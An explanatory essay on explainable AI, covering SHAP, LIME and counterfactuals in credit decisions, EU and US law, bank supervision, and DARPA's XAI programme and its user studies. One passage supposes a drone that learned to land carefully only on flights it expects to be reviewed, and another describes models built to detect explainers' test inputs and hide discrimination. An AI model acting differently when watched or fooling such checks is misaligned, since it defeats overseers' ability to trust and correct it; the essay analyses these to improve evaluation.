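SHAP uses an idea that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953. Shapley wanted to divide the winnings of a group fairly among its members when some members are worth more in combination than alone. In credit, the members are the input variables, such as debt and payment history, and the winnings are the difference between the applicant's risk score and some baseline score. The share of variable *i* is

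$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

Here *N* is the set of all *n* variables, *S* is any group of them without *i*, and *v(S)* is the model's output given the applicant's values for the variables in *S* and baseline values for the rest. The bracket is the change in output when *i* joins the group. The fraction is the proportion of all orderings in which exactly the members of *S* come before *i*. A variable's share is the change it makes when the applicant's values replace the baseline values one at a time, averaged over every possible order.

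Shapley proved that only this formula satisfies all four of the following conditions. The shares add up to the total. Two variables that make the same difference to every group get equal shares. A variable that never makes a difference gets nothing. If someone adds two models together, each variable's share in the combined model is the sum of its shares in the original two.

These conditions are attractive to a lender that has to rank reasons, but meeting them doesn't make the shares a description of the model. For example, two models might predict risk from two possible problems, high debt and a missed payment. Model A adds 10 points of risk only if an applicant has both, while Model B adds 5 points for each.

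| Applicant has | Risk under model A | Risk under model B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither problem | 0 | 0 |
| High debt only | 0 | 5 |
| Missed payment only | 0 | 5 |
| Both problems | 10 | 10 |

Suppose an applicant has both problems and the baseline applicant has neither. The problems can be added to the baseline in either order. In model A, debt adds 0 if it comes first and 10 if it comes second, because the missed payment is already there, so its average is 5. In model B, debt adds 5 in either order, so its average is also 5. The same calculation for the missed payment gives 5 in both models.

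Either lender would therefore give the applicant the same two reasons, existing debt and a missed payment, ranked equally. Both notices would be lawful and correctly calculated. Yet the models give different results for her neighbour, who has high debt but has never missed a payment. Only model A rates him as safe as someone with neither problem.

Whether the two models give exactly the same points depends on the baseline. In practice, SHAP usually compares an applicant with a sample of other applicants. Suppose a fifth of the sample have high debt, a fifth have missed a payment, and the two problems are unrelated. Each problem then gets 4.8 points in model A and 4 in model B. But the two problems still get equal points within each model, so the notice is the same.

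A bank's own staff could tell the models apart by calculating shares for many applicants, including those with only one problem, or by measuring how variables interact. The applicant has only her own notice. The notice may be enough for the purposes behind the US rule, since she learns which two facts counted against her, but it wouldn't be enough to predict what the model would do with another applicant.

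The formula also takes a lot of computation, because it requires the model's output for every possible group of variables, and the number of groups doubles with each variable added. Twenty variables produce more than a million groups. SHAP therefore usually estimates the shares from a sample of groups, though a faster exact method exists for models built from decision trees.

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin published in 2016, makes many slightly altered copies of the applicant's record and runs the model on each. It then fits a simple weighted sum to the results, counting the copies most like the original more heavily. The largest weights in that sum are the explanation. The sum is something like a scorecard that applies only to that applicant and very similar ones.

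Pérez-Cruz and colleagues warn that such techniques can produce a very different explanation after a small change in the applicant's data. They also note that researchers have not agreed on how to measure whether an explanation is correct, which is a problem for a lender with a legal duty to be accurate.

### Counterfactuals and the unopened black box

In Europe, the GDPR entitles people to "meaningful" information about certain fully automated decisions and lets them contest those decisions. Legal scholars disagreed over whether this amounted to a right to an explanation. Nannini and colleagues recount that some thought the provisions provided a framework for transparency, while others found them too vague to use. The GDPR's text didn't make clear what kind of explanation would be enough.

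In *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (2017), Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed a way around the argument. They suggested giving people counterfactual statements, such as one giving the higher income at which the bank would have made the loan, to help them understand a decision, contest it or get a better one next time. They deliberately didn't try to convey how the model works, because they thought its internal logic would be hard to explain to lay people and often of little use to them, and that disclosing it could expose trade secrets.

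To find such a statement, they solve an optimisation problem:

$$\arg\min_{x'}\max_{\lambda}\ \lambda\,\bigl(f(x')-y'\bigr)^2+d(x,x')$$

In this formula, *x* is the applicant's real record, *x′* is an imaginary one, *f* is the model and *y′* is the output she wanted. The first term is large when the model's output for *x′* is far from *y′*. The second, *d*, measures how far *x′* is from *x*. A computer searches for the *x′* that makes the whole expression small, then raises λ, which gives the first term more weight, and repeats the search until the output is close enough to *y′*. The result is the nearest imaginary applicant who would have got the loan.

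"Nearest" has to be defined, because income and missed payments are measured in different units. Wachter and colleagues divide the change in each variable by a measure of how much that variable typically varies across the data, then add up the results. This also tends to produce explanations that are easier to read because only a few variables change.

Counterfactuals can sometimes distinguish model A from model B. Suppose both lenders refuse anyone with 5 or more points of risk. Under model A, an applicant with both problems would get the loan if she cleared her debt, because her risk would fall to 0. Under model B it would fall only to 5, so she would also need a clean payment record. If the lenders instead refuse only applicants with 10 or more points, clearing the debt is enough under either model, and the two counterfactuals are identical. A counterfactual gives information about the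 model only along the path between the applicant and the lender's cut-off.

In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2020), Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan compared the European proposal with the US duty and found that both assume a variable corresponds to something a person can act on. Both also ignore the chance that the lender will have replaced the model by the time an applicant reapplies. A refusal usually has many possible counterfactuals, and the lender decides which change to mention without knowing the applicant well. One applicant could easily pay off a card but not raise her income, while another could do the reverse.

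Counterfactuals are nonetheless popular with regulators. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues think, probably rightly, that an ordinary customer may get more from hearing that with 15% less debt she would have got the mortgage than from a technical account of the model.

### What the EU Court of Justice requires

The Court of Justice ruled on the meaning of "meaningful information" on 27 February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, a credit information company, rated the customer's finances as inadequate. The customer asked how the assessment worked, and Dun & Bradstreet resisted giving more detail, arguing in part that its method was a trade secret.

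The Court held that the customer was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation from the company of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the personal data to reach the result. A complex formula or algorithm isn't enough, and neither is a detailed description of every step, because an ordinary person couldn't use either. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell someone how far different personal data would have led to a different result.

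That suggestion is close to what Wachter and colleagues proposed. The Court also tied the information to the person's ability to challenge the decision, which supplied a purpose that the GDPR's critics had found missing. But a counterfactual differs from an account of the principles actually applied, as models A and B show when the cut-off is 10. The Court said only that information about different data might suffice, so a company that sends just a counterfactual takes some legal risk.

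Trade secrets don't automatically override the right to an explanation, and national law can't exempt them all. If a company believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the two sides' interests in that case. This process can end a model's secrecy, but a judge who receives the full model may still find it too complicated to understand.

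The ruling also affects the companies that produce scores. In 2023, in a case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA, the Court had decided that producing a score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender or other business relies heavily on it. These companies therefore can't always send a refused customer back to the lender for an explanation.

US and European law now overlap more than they did. Both require reasons that are true of the system that made the decision. A US lender must give these reasons, or offer to, with every refusal, but they can be very brief. A European company must respond when someone asks, with an answer good enough to support a challenge to the decision.

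### The competition to explain a black box

In 2018 FICO, working with Google and several universities, ran an Explainable Machine Learning Challenge. Entrants received about 10,000 anonymised applications from US homeowners for a line of credit secured on their homes. Each application had 23 variables, and entrants had to predict who would fall seriously behind on payments within two years. The organisers intended teams to build a black-box model and then explain it.

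Rudin's team at Duke University entered a readable model instead of a black box, after finding that it predicted about as well as the best black boxes they could train. The model sorts the variables into ten small groups, scores each group, and combines the scores into an overall risk. A loan officer can see how much each group contributed and trace that contribution to individual variables. A team from IBM won the main prize with another readable model, which consisted of a few if-then rules. The Duke team received a separate award from FICO.

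FICO chose the problem, supplied the data and expected entrants to use black boxes, but the winning team did not use one. A funder's framing doesn't always determine what researchers do, at least when they disagree with it and have other sources of income.

Rudin argues more generally that choosing a model people can read often doesn't reduce accuracy on tables of meaningful variables, such as credit files. When many models fit the same data about equally well, at least one of them is likely to be simple. She also argues that black boxes persist partly because a company can sell access to a secret model more easily than it can charge for a few rules that fit on a card. She proposes that nobody should use a black box for a high-stakes decision if a readable model performs as well. As a weaker alternative, anyone introducing a black box would have to report how accurate a readable model was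 on the same task.

Readable models are sometimes less accurate than complex ones. FICO's dataset was small by a lender's standards, and its variables were already summaries of a borrower's credit history, including one that was a combined measure of risk. Experts had done much of the work of preparing these variables before the competition began, which favours simple models. A lender with millions of customers and a record of every transaction may find patterns that a few rules would miss. At that scale, even a slight gain in accuracy can mean many more sound loans, including to people whom an older scorecard would have refused.

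Pérez-Cruz and colleagues take this reply seriously and suggest that supervisors could let banks use a complex model that falls somewhat short on explainability if its performance is "unambiguously and significantly better" than that of simpler ones. But they would first ask developers to justify the complex model by comparing it with simpler ones, which is very close to Rudin's weaker proposal. They also note that Canadian regulators and industry experts doubt that complex models always predict better. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how often a real gain exists, and a bank can find out whether there is one in its own case by building both models.

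A second reply is that some firms use models they don't own. In the UK survey, about half the firms said they only partly understood the AI technologies they used, because other companies had supplied them. A bank in this position can't make the model readable, so a post hoc explanation may be all it can get. This explains the demand for such explanations but doesn't make them more accurate.

### A biased model that looked fair

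A lender that discriminates would have a strong reason to want a misleading explanation of its model, and it chooses both the model and the method of explaining it. The problem was less pressing in medicine, because a hospital has little reason to want such an explanation.

In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Slack and colleagues, including Singh, one of LIME's inventors, showed that such a lender could get away with it. Both methods test a model on artificial records, many of which don't look much like those of real people. The group therefore built models that discriminated by race or gender when a record looked real but not when it looked artificial. For many of the people these models classified, the explanations ranked a harmless variable first and either ranked the real reason lower or omitted it. The technique worked better against LIME than against SHAP.

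The experiment shows that a LIME or SHAP report that shows no bias isn't evidence of fairness if the company under suspicion produced the model. It doesn't show that any lender has used this trick, and more realistic artificial records would make the trick harder. Someone who compared the decisions given to real men and women with otherwise similar records could have caught the bias without any explanation.

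### What bank supervisors ask for in 2026

Supervisors also want explanations, because they need to know that a bank understands the models it depends on, whether or not any customer has complained. For 15 years the main US statement on this was SR 11-7, guidance on "model risk" that the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) issued in April 2011. The agencies asked banks to document their models, have independent staff check that the reasoning behind them was sound, and monitor the results. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues observe that guidelines of this kind mostly don't mention explainability, but are hard to follow without it. They also point out that riskier models need more scrutiny, and that a model counts as riskier partly because nobody can explain it, so supervisors demand the most explanation for the models that are hardest to explain.

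The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced SR 11-7 on 17 April 2026. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), which announced the same change to national banks, describes the new guidance as most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The guidance contains no enforceable standards, and examiners won't criticise a bank for departing from it. It also excludes AI agents and generative AI, such as language models, because they are new and changing quickly.

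At the same time, the OCC withdrew some older documents, including a 1997 bulletin on examining credit scoring models and a handbook for examiners. Under the handbook's 2021 edition, if a model's soundness was hard to judge, someone had to decide whether the model was explainable enough for its intended use.

The agencies still worry about the subject. In a spring 2026 risk report, the OCC named "lack of explainability" among the challenges of advanced AI, according to Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026). In November the Federal Reserve warned that rent and employment records used to assess applicants can act as proxies for unfair lending, as PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) reported. A list of reasons can hide this problem, because "employment history" may be an accurate reason for a refusal and still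 stand in for something the lender isn't allowed to consider.

On 4 November 2026 the OCC partly filled the gap that the April guidance had left. Its *Super Intelligence* (2026) introduces a framework for examiners that covers banks' use of AI in credit decisions, among other things. "Super intelligence" is the US government's new official term for artificial intelligence, including ordinary systems, following a recent executive order. The framework applies mainly to generative AI and agents. The OCC advises examiners to scrutinize a system more closely when its failure would do more damage, rather than when its technology is more sophisticated.

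Explainability is a modest part of this scheme. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists it as one of several factors a bank could consider when rating a system's risk, along with how easily the system's decisions can be reversed and how sensitive its data are. The OCC acknowledges that opaque systems may make outcomes harder to explain, but the framework creates no new requirements, and the OCC confirms that banks' legal duties stay the same.

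The central bank of the United Arab Emirates has stricter standards, under which a bank must treat a purchased model as unfit for use if the bank doesn't fully understand it. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues prefer a compromise. They would let a bank use a high-performing model that is hard to explain if the bank adds other protections, such as frequent tests of whether outputs stay stable, human oversight and an automatic cut-off for extreme situations. Where a model determines how much capital a bank must hold, they would limit the model to certain kinds of lending or set a stricter minimum. These protections, which resemble the validation and monitoring that critics of medical explanations wanted, would partly replace explanation as a safeguard.

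Better Markets, a US group that campaigns for tougher financial regulation, objects that the OCC's framework doesn't address the risk of AI rejecting creditworthy people without a clear reason, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026). The group wants a guaranteed explanation for every adverse credit decision made with AI, and independent audits of lending models. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act already largely meets the first demand. Independent audits could achieve more, because an auditor who can run a lender's model on any record she chooses can tell model A from model B by testing just one applicant with high debt and no missed payments.

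## What DARPA asked for: explanations that let an operator trust a system

DARPA's explanation programme was meant for people such as intelligence analysts and drone operators, who have to decide what to do with each new output from a system. A borrower who has been refused a loan, by contrast, wants to know the reasons for a decision that has already been made. The term "explainable AI", however, came from a system for training officers.

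### The Army game that gave the field its name

Researchers usually trace the term "explainable AI" to Full Spectrum Command, a computer game built for the US Army by a University of Southern California institute and a commercial games company. *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence System for Small-unit Tactical Behavior* (Van Lent, Fisher and Mancuso, 2004) describes the game and its "Explainable AI (XAI)" feature. The Army paid for the work, and the Singapore Armed Forces funded the next version.

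The player is a captain who commands about 120 soldiers in a town. He plans the mission, and the game's AI carries out his orders. If he orders a platoon to clear a building, the AI sends one squad to secure the perimeter and the rest to assault the building, then divides the assault by floor and by room. After so many steps, a captain who lost might not see how his orders led to the result, and might blame the AI for his own bad plan.

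The XAI feature was meant to prevent that. While replaying the mission, the captain could click on a soldier and choose a question from a menu. If he asked about the platoon's mission, the answer might be that it was to clear a building by securing the perimeter and then assaulting. The program filled in these sentences from a log of what the AI had done, so they were faithful.

The explanations were also shallow. The game could report that the perimeter came before the assault, but not why, because nobody had put the reason into the program. Van Lent and colleagues took MYCIN as one of their models and ran into the same problem that Clancey had found with its tetracycline rule.

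Early versions also explained what squads and four-man teams were doing. The developers removed those explanations, partly to keep captains' attention on their platoons and partly because the explanations exposed behaviour that didn't match Army doctrine. This was reasonable for a training product, since a captain shouldn't learn the wrong doctrine from it. But anyone inspecting the AI would have wanted to keep the explanations, because they revealed a fault that nobody could see by watching the soldiers.

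In a 2003 evaluation, the Army asked soldiers about the game but didn't test the explanations. The same institute later developed the explanations as a teaching aid, and *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Training and Tutoring*, by Lane, Core and colleagues, describes work on adding an automated tutor.

### The analyst who had to sign her name

DARPA formulated its own XAI programme in 2015 and ran it from 2017 to 2021, according to *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program* by Gunning, Vorm and colleagues. The August 2016 solicitation cites the paper on the Army game but concerns machine learning, where there is no log of readable steps to consult.

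DARPA wanted explanations for end users who depend on a system's decisions, recommendations or actions. One example was an intelligence analyst whose software recommends activity to investigate. In TechTalks' *Inside DARPA's effort to create explainable artificial intelligence* (2019), Gunning, the programme's manager, recalls meeting an analyst who had to put her name on any recommendation she passed on, and who would get the blame, rather than the algorithm, if it was wrong. DARPA's other example was a test operator who tries out a new autonomous system and has to decide how to use it on future missions.

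DARPA's slides for applicants list six questions that such a user might have. Two are about why the system chose a particular output and why it didn't choose a different one. The other four are about how the system behaves in general: when it succeeds, when it fails, when the user can rely on it, and how to correct its mistakes. DARPA was therefore asking for more explanation than lenders have to give an applicant they refuse.

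Gunning told TechTalks he was glad that DARPA hadn't focused on developers, who were already getting plenty of new tools for visualising neural networks. The focus on users affected the programme's name. Gunning and Aha write in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* that DARPA preferred "explainable" to "interpretable" or "transparent" because it wanted systems that people could understand through effective explanations, and because it was interested in the psychology of explaining.

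### Two test problems

DARPA asked teams to work on data analysis, autonomy or both. In the data analysis problem, an analyst searches large amounts of video and other material. The system picks out items of interest, such as two trucks being loaded, and explains each choice. The analyst then decides which items to report or pursue. Such systems raise many false alarms, and their accuracy can drift as the data change, so DARPA wanted explanations that would help analysts notice both problems.

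In the autonomy problem, an operator sends a simulated drone on a series of missions. The drone has learned what to do through trial and error guided by a reward (reinforcement learning). Afterwards the system explains its behaviour in a review much like the one in the Army game, and the operator decides which tasks to delegate to it in future. DARPA was interested in high-level decisions, such as which route to take, and not in how the drone controls its motors.

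Analysts already had the first problem, but the second was expected to come later. In early 2019, Gunning said that autonomous systems trained by deep learning were "not quite out on the field yet".

For the first 18 months, teams could choose their own test problems. One team trained a simulated system to find lost hikers in a national park. Most teams recruited students or online workers as test users, and Gunning hoped to move on to military personnel later. For the remaining 30 months, DARPA planned to have the Naval Research Laboratory, the programme's independent evaluator, set common problems for comparing the teams.

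### Three strategies and a chart without data

DARPA suggested three technical strategies, though applicants could propose something else.

Deep explanation means altering a neural network, or adding to it, so that it produces explanations. A team led by the University of California, Berkeley worked on networks made of modules, each of which learns to recognise one concept. Another approach was to train a second network to write explanations of the first one's outputs. A slide from DARPA's 2017 update illustrates this with a caption that identifies a downy woodpecker by its black and white colouring and the red spot on its crown. The solicitation notes that a second network might write explanations without identifying the features the first network used. The caption could therefore describe woodpeckers accurately but be wrong about how the classifier recognised one.

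The strategy called interpretable models is to learn a model that is readable from the start. DARPA's examples include lists of if-then rules, which Rudin helped to develop, and models of cause and effect.

Model induction means experimenting on a model from outside, without changing it, to infer a simpler approximation. DARPA's example was LIME. A team led by Charles River Analytics planned to run millions of simulated cases through a system and summarise the results as a causal model. This strategy works on almost any model, but the user reads a description of the approximation, not of the original model.

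All three assumed what DARPA called an "inherent tension" between how well a model predicts and how explainable it is. A chart in DARPA's slides puts deep learning at the accurate but opaque end and decision trees at the readable but less accurate end, with other techniques in between. DARPA labeled the chart's explainability axis "notional" and included no measurements.

This assumption is too strong as a general rule. The readable pneumonia model did at least as well as a random forest, and Rudin's team built a readable model that matched its best black boxes on FICO's credit data. But both models used tables of named variables. DARPA had chosen video and drone control, where the inputs are often pixels and it is much harder to get good results from simple readable models, so the assumption was more reasonable for DARPA's problems than for credit or hospital records.

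DARPA also funded interpretable models as a hedge, but its evaluation didn't require teams to find out whether a simple, readable model would have been enough. Gunning and Aha list four conditions for the experiments: the new system with full, partial or no explanations, and a state-of-the-art system that can't produce explanations. Comparing these is a good way to find out whether explanations help users, but none of the four conditions uses such a model.

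### How DARPA proposed to measure an explanation

| Category | What DARPA proposed to measure |
|---|---|
| User satisfaction | how clear and useful users say the explanation is |
| Mental model | whether users understand single decisions and the model as a whole, know its strengths and weaknesses, and can predict what it will do and how to intervene |
| Task performance | whether the explanation improves users' decisions, including on artificial tasks that test their understanding |
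| Trust | whether users trust and use the system appropriately in future |
| Correctability ("extra credit") | whether errors can be identified and corrected, including by further training |

DARPA's evaluation scheme is more demanding than the tests of acceptance common in medicine. Its "mental model" category is particularly useful because it includes users' predictions of what a system will do. A user may be wrong when she says she understands a drone, but if she can predict what it will do in a new situation, she has learned something about it.

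DARPA gave only extra credit for correcting errors because it thought this was "beyond the reach of most current machine learning techniques". That was probably a fair judgement of the technology. Making correction optional also suited the chosen user, since an analyst who doubts a recommendation can ignore it without repairing the model.

DARPA called measuring explanations a research challenge in its own right and hired a team, led by the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, to work on it. The team was to review the psychology of explanation, advise the developers and build a computational model to predict how well an explanation would work. In the team's diagram of the process, included in DARPA's 2017 update, an explanation revises the user's mental model, and a better mental model enables better performance. The diagram also shows the user's initial trust or mistrust changing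 into appropriate trust.

That last step was a hypothesis. In the chest X-ray experiment, biased models misled clinicians even though the clinicians saw heat maps that pointed to irrelevant areas. Gunning and Aha allow for this, writing that the process may lead to appropriate or inappropriate trust.

### Trust and appropriate trust

Appropriate trust means relying on a system when it is right and not when it is wrong. Gunning told TechTalks that the aim was to give users a "calibrated" idea of how to use the AI, rather than have them trust or mistrust it blindly. Increasing users' trust is a different goal and can conflict with this one.

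In a hypothetical example, an operator's drone proposes 100 landing sites, of which 80 are safe and 20 aren't. She accepts or rejects each one, and decides correctly when she accepts a safe site or rejects an unsafe one.

| What she sees | Safe sites accepted (of 80) | Unsafe sites accepted (of 20) | Total accepted | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 60 | 10 | 70 | 70 |
| Persuasive explanation | 76 | 19 | 95 | 77 |
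| Informative explanation | 72 | 3 | 75 | 89 |

The persuasive explanation raises her trust, from 70 acceptances to 95. But she now accepts 95% of both the safe and the unsafe sites, so she can no longer tell them apart. The informative explanation changes when she relies on the drone but hardly changes how often.

The persuasive explanation also improves her task performance, from 70 right decisions to 77, because the drone is usually right and almost anything that makes her agree with it more often will help. She would get 80 right if she accepted every site without looking. A researcher who measured only satisfaction and overall performance might well report that the persuasive explanation worked.

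The harm becomes obvious if the drone gets worse. Suppose half the sites it proposes are unsafe, perhaps because it is flying over unfamiliar ground, and the operator still accepts each kind of site at the same rate as before. She would then make about 62 right decisions with no explanation and only 50 with the persuasive one. Accepting an unsafe site is also a worse mistake than rejecting a safe one, because it may destroy the drone rather than waste a few minutes. Even in the original case, the persuasive explanation nearly doubles the number of unsafe landings.

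To measure appropriate trust, a researcher has to include enough wrong outputs and report the results for them separately from those for the right ones. DARPA listed "appropriate future use and trust" but didn't specify either step in the solicitation. It left teams to propose their own measures for the first phase.

### What DARPA paid, and what it told Congress

The programme had 11 development teams and the psychology team. DARPA had told applicants to expect roughly $800,000 to $2 million a year for each development team, and Charles River Analytics said its four-year contract was worth close to $8 million, near the top of that range. DARPA also required every development team to include both a machine learning group and a group that studied how people interact with computers. Many of the techniques already existed, but the funding brought together researchers who might otherwise have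 worked separately.

DARPA's *Exhibit R-2A, RDT&E Project Justification* (2018), part of its budget request to Congress, lists $11.1 million for XAI in the 2017 fiscal year. The following year's request lists $17.4 million for 2018 and $18.8 million for 2019, and asks for $26.1 million for 2020. If Congress granted the 2020 amount in full, the total is about $73 million, not counting any spending in 2021.

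In these budget documents, DARPA told Congress that AI systems must be able to explain themselves if developers, users and senior leaders are to feel "confident enough to deploy and use" them. A persuasive explanation would serve that purpose as well as an informative one, at least until something went wrong. In the same passage, DARPA called for explanations that military users can "understand and trust", without the word "appropriately" that qualifies trust in the solicitation. Agencies write budget documents to win money, so the solicitation is better evidence of what researchers had to do. Still, the wording suggests that DARPA also wanted people to accept AI systems, as the MYCIN group had earlier wanted doctors to accept its system.

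### What the measures reward and what they leave out

Nearly everything on DARPA's list concerns how an explanation affects its user, and nothing on it checks whether the explanation matches how the system reached its output. A team could do well with an explanation that users found clear and helpful but that described the wrong process.

DARPA came close to inviting this in one sentence of the solicitation. Under model induction, it suggested that teams might use reasoning and story generation to "rationalize" plausible explanations of a system's reasoning. To rationalize usually means to supply a respectable reason after the fact, which is what Claude did when it described carrying the 1. DARPA offered this only as a possibility, and elsewhere it asked for explanations of the system's actual rationale. But its measures gave teams no direct reason to prefer the actual rationale to a plausible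 story.

The best safeguard was to test whether operators could predict what the system would do. An operator who misunderstands how the drone chooses landing sites will probably predict wrongly once the terrain changes. The test works only if it includes cases where the true and false accounts imply different behaviour, just as telling credit models A and B apart required the right test applicant.

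The same difficulty affects DARPA's request for global understanding. Gunning expected some systems to give only local explanations, from which users would build their own general picture. An operator who had seen the drone's explanations over many flat fields might be confident but wrong about how it would behave over hillsides.

DARPA's examples of failure are false alarms, drift and missions the designers hadn't planned for. In each case, the system does the operator's job badly. DARPA didn't ask how an explanation might reveal that a system had learned to pursue an aim different from its operator's.

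Suppose training rewarded a drone for landings that its supervisors approved, and the drone learned to avoid risky sites only on flights that someone would review. The operator would see careful landings and read clear explanations of them. She would correctly predict the next reviewed landing, and her trust would look appropriate on every flight in the test. The measures would show a problem only if the evaluator also checked flights where the drone detected no sign that anyone would review them.

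In 2016 this was a remote worry about systems that labelled video or flew in simulators, so the omission is understandable. DARPA also dealt with part of the problem in its Assured Autonomy programme, which it described as an outgrowth of XAI and which received nearly as much money as XAI in 2018 and 2019. Its researchers worked on mathematical proofs and monitoring to guarantee that learning systems stay within safety limits. Such a limit could stop the drone from landing on a steep slope even if nobody was watching or knew what the drone had learned to aim for.

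## What the DARPA programme found, and what DARPA asks for now

DARPA's explanation programme ended in 2021, after its teams tested explanations on about 12,700 people. In their retrospective that year, Gunning, Vorm and colleagues reported that users preferred systems that gave decisions with explanations over systems that gave only decisions. But explanations improved performance only when the task was hard enough that users needed help.

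Two parts of the 2016 plan didn't work out. DARPA dropped the common test problems meant for comparing teams, so each team kept testing its explanations on its own problem. An explanation that worked for a simulated drone might have failed in a video search, and the programme had no good way to find out. The psychology team reviewed theories of explanation, but the programme could not build a computational model to predict how well an explanation would work. With such a model, developers could have discarded bad explanations without recruiting anyone to read them.

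### What the experiments with users showed

*Explainable AI (XAI)*, a set of July 2021 slides by Turek, who managed the programme at the time, shows how participants took part in its experiments. Researchers guided about 1,900 through an experiment, in person or by video call. The other 10,800 worked through one alone, for example on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small tasks for pay. People on such sites are easy to recruit, but they have little in common with an analyst who is responsible for her recommendations.

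Turek also reports that the mental effort of interpreting an explanation can make users perform worse. An analyst who can see at a glance that a photograph shows two trucks gains nothing from an explanation, and one who has to decipher a complicated chart for each photograph may do worse than with no chart. Explanations therefore help when the task is hard enough to need one and the explanation is easy enough to interpret, and developers have to find that balance for each task.

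Users' preference for explanations is weak evidence that explanations work. Researchers at Rutgers University and GE Healthcare got a more useful result with an algorithm that detects collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. Their method explains the algorithm's answer by showing other X-rays it has classified, chosen because they should best teach the viewer why it gave that answer. Radiologists in the study could predict the algorithm's answer better than they could predict the patient's condition, so they had learned something about the algorithm itself, presumably including some of its mistakes.

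Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, built a self-driving system that let users give it advice as written rules, which can supply knowledge of the world that the training data lacked. According to Turek, advice made the car safer and raised users' trust much more than explanations alone did. In this case, at least some of the extra trust was deserved, because the system had improved.

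Turek also reports that explanations were more helpful when the AI was wrong, and particularly valuable in unusual cases. This would be the programme's most important result, because appropriate trust depends on noticing errors. But the slides give no figures, and the experiments with clinicians suggest the opposite.

Druce, Niehaus and colleagues (2021), of the development team led by Charles River Analytics, were less optimistic about what users learn. They concluded that explanations need to be closely tailored to the situation. They also found that many agents that seemed to perform very well were brittle, and that people formed wildly wrong ideas of how an AI worked and were slow to give them up.

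### Oregon State's three attempts

*From “no clear winner” to an effective Explainable Artificial Intelligence process*, by Dodge, Anderson and colleagues, describes how a team at Oregon State University changed its approach twice as it learned more about what users needed. The team wanted a user to be able to say in what circumstances she would let an AI play a strategy game for her.

In their first game, an agent trained by reinforcement learning controlled a tank in the middle of a map divided into four quadrants and had to choose which quadrant to attack. The researchers recruited 124 people with no training in AI and divided them into four groups. One group saw saliency maps, which show where on the screen the agent focused its attention. Another saw reward bars, which show how many points the agent predicted each choice would earn from each type of reward. A third group saw both, and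 a fourth saw neither.

Over two hours, participants worked through 14 of the agent's decisions. They predicted each decision, then saw it along with any explanation. At the end, they wrote down how they thought the agent worked, and the researchers scored their answers.

Only the group with both kinds of explanation wrote significantly better accounts than the group with none. Reward bars helped people predict the agent's next move more than saliency maps did, but in every group the success rate varied widely from one decision to the next. The study found no evidence that any group got better at predicting as the session went on. If each explanation had improved people's understanding of the agent, as the psychology team's theory suggested, their predictions should have improved too. Perhaps people learned a little, but the varying difficulty of the decisions hid it.

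Dodge and colleagues suspected that people couldn't form a coherent model of the agent because the agent had no coherent model of its own. It had learned which actions tended to lead to rewards, but not what would happen next. So they built a new agent for a game based on StarCraft II. Like a chess program, this agent predicts how the game might continue after each possible action, arranges these possibilities in a tree and picks the most promising branch.

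That tree is a record of how the agent chose, much like MYCIN's record of its rules, so an explanation drawn from it is faithful. Dodge and colleagues call the full tree a complete explanation of the decision, but it doesn't explain the predictions or the estimates of how good each position is, which come from neural networks. A user can see that the agent bought a unit because it expected a strong position afterwards, but not why it expected that. The full tree was also far too big to read, so the display showed only part of it.

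The team then compared 11 students who saw trees with 11 who saw the same display without any information about the future. The team counted the remarks in which students used the explanation to discuss the agent's reasoning.

| Type of remark | Without look-ahead | With look-ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Reads off what the explanation shows | 7 | 23 |
| Draws a conclusion about how the agent thinks | 9 | 16 |
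| Reports a flaw or something confusing | 4 | 9 |
| Total | 20 | 48 |

Ten of the 11 students with trees made at least one such remark, compared with five of the other 11. The study was small, and a remark that draws on an explanation can still be mistaken, but the result encouraged the team to continue.

The researchers saw that these students were spending much of their effort working out how to use the explanations. The third attempt therefore kept the same explanations and changed the procedure. It borrowed the after-action review, which the US Army devised in the 1970s to help soldiers learn from exercises. At each step, the user says what she thinks the agent should do, watches what it does, explains why it did that, and writes down what she has learned.

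To test the review procedure, the team asked experienced players to find ten flaws in the agent's reasoning. The flaws had arisen in training rather than being planted. All the players saw the same explanations, but only some followed the procedure. Those who did reported 13.2 problems on average, compared with 6.3 for the others. They also found a significantly larger share of the real flaws and raised proportionately fewer false alarms.

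This may be the best evidence the programme produced that explanations can help ordinary users find an AI's faults. It also suggests that the explanation was only part of what they needed. The team thinks it mattered that users had to commit to a prediction before they saw what the agent did, though the team didn't test that step separately.

### Do explanations make people accept wrong answers?

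Outside the programme, Bansal and colleagues (2021) studied the effect of explanations when an AI and its user are about equally good at a task. In earlier experiments in which explanations seemed to help, the AI was usually better at the task than the people it advised, so their scores may have risen only because they agreed with it more often, as with the invented drone operator.

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal and colleagues had people judge whether reviews of beer and books were positive, and answer reasoning questions from the US law school entrance exam. People who had advice from an AI could do better than either they or the AI did alone. Adding explanations didn't increase the benefit, and it made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong.

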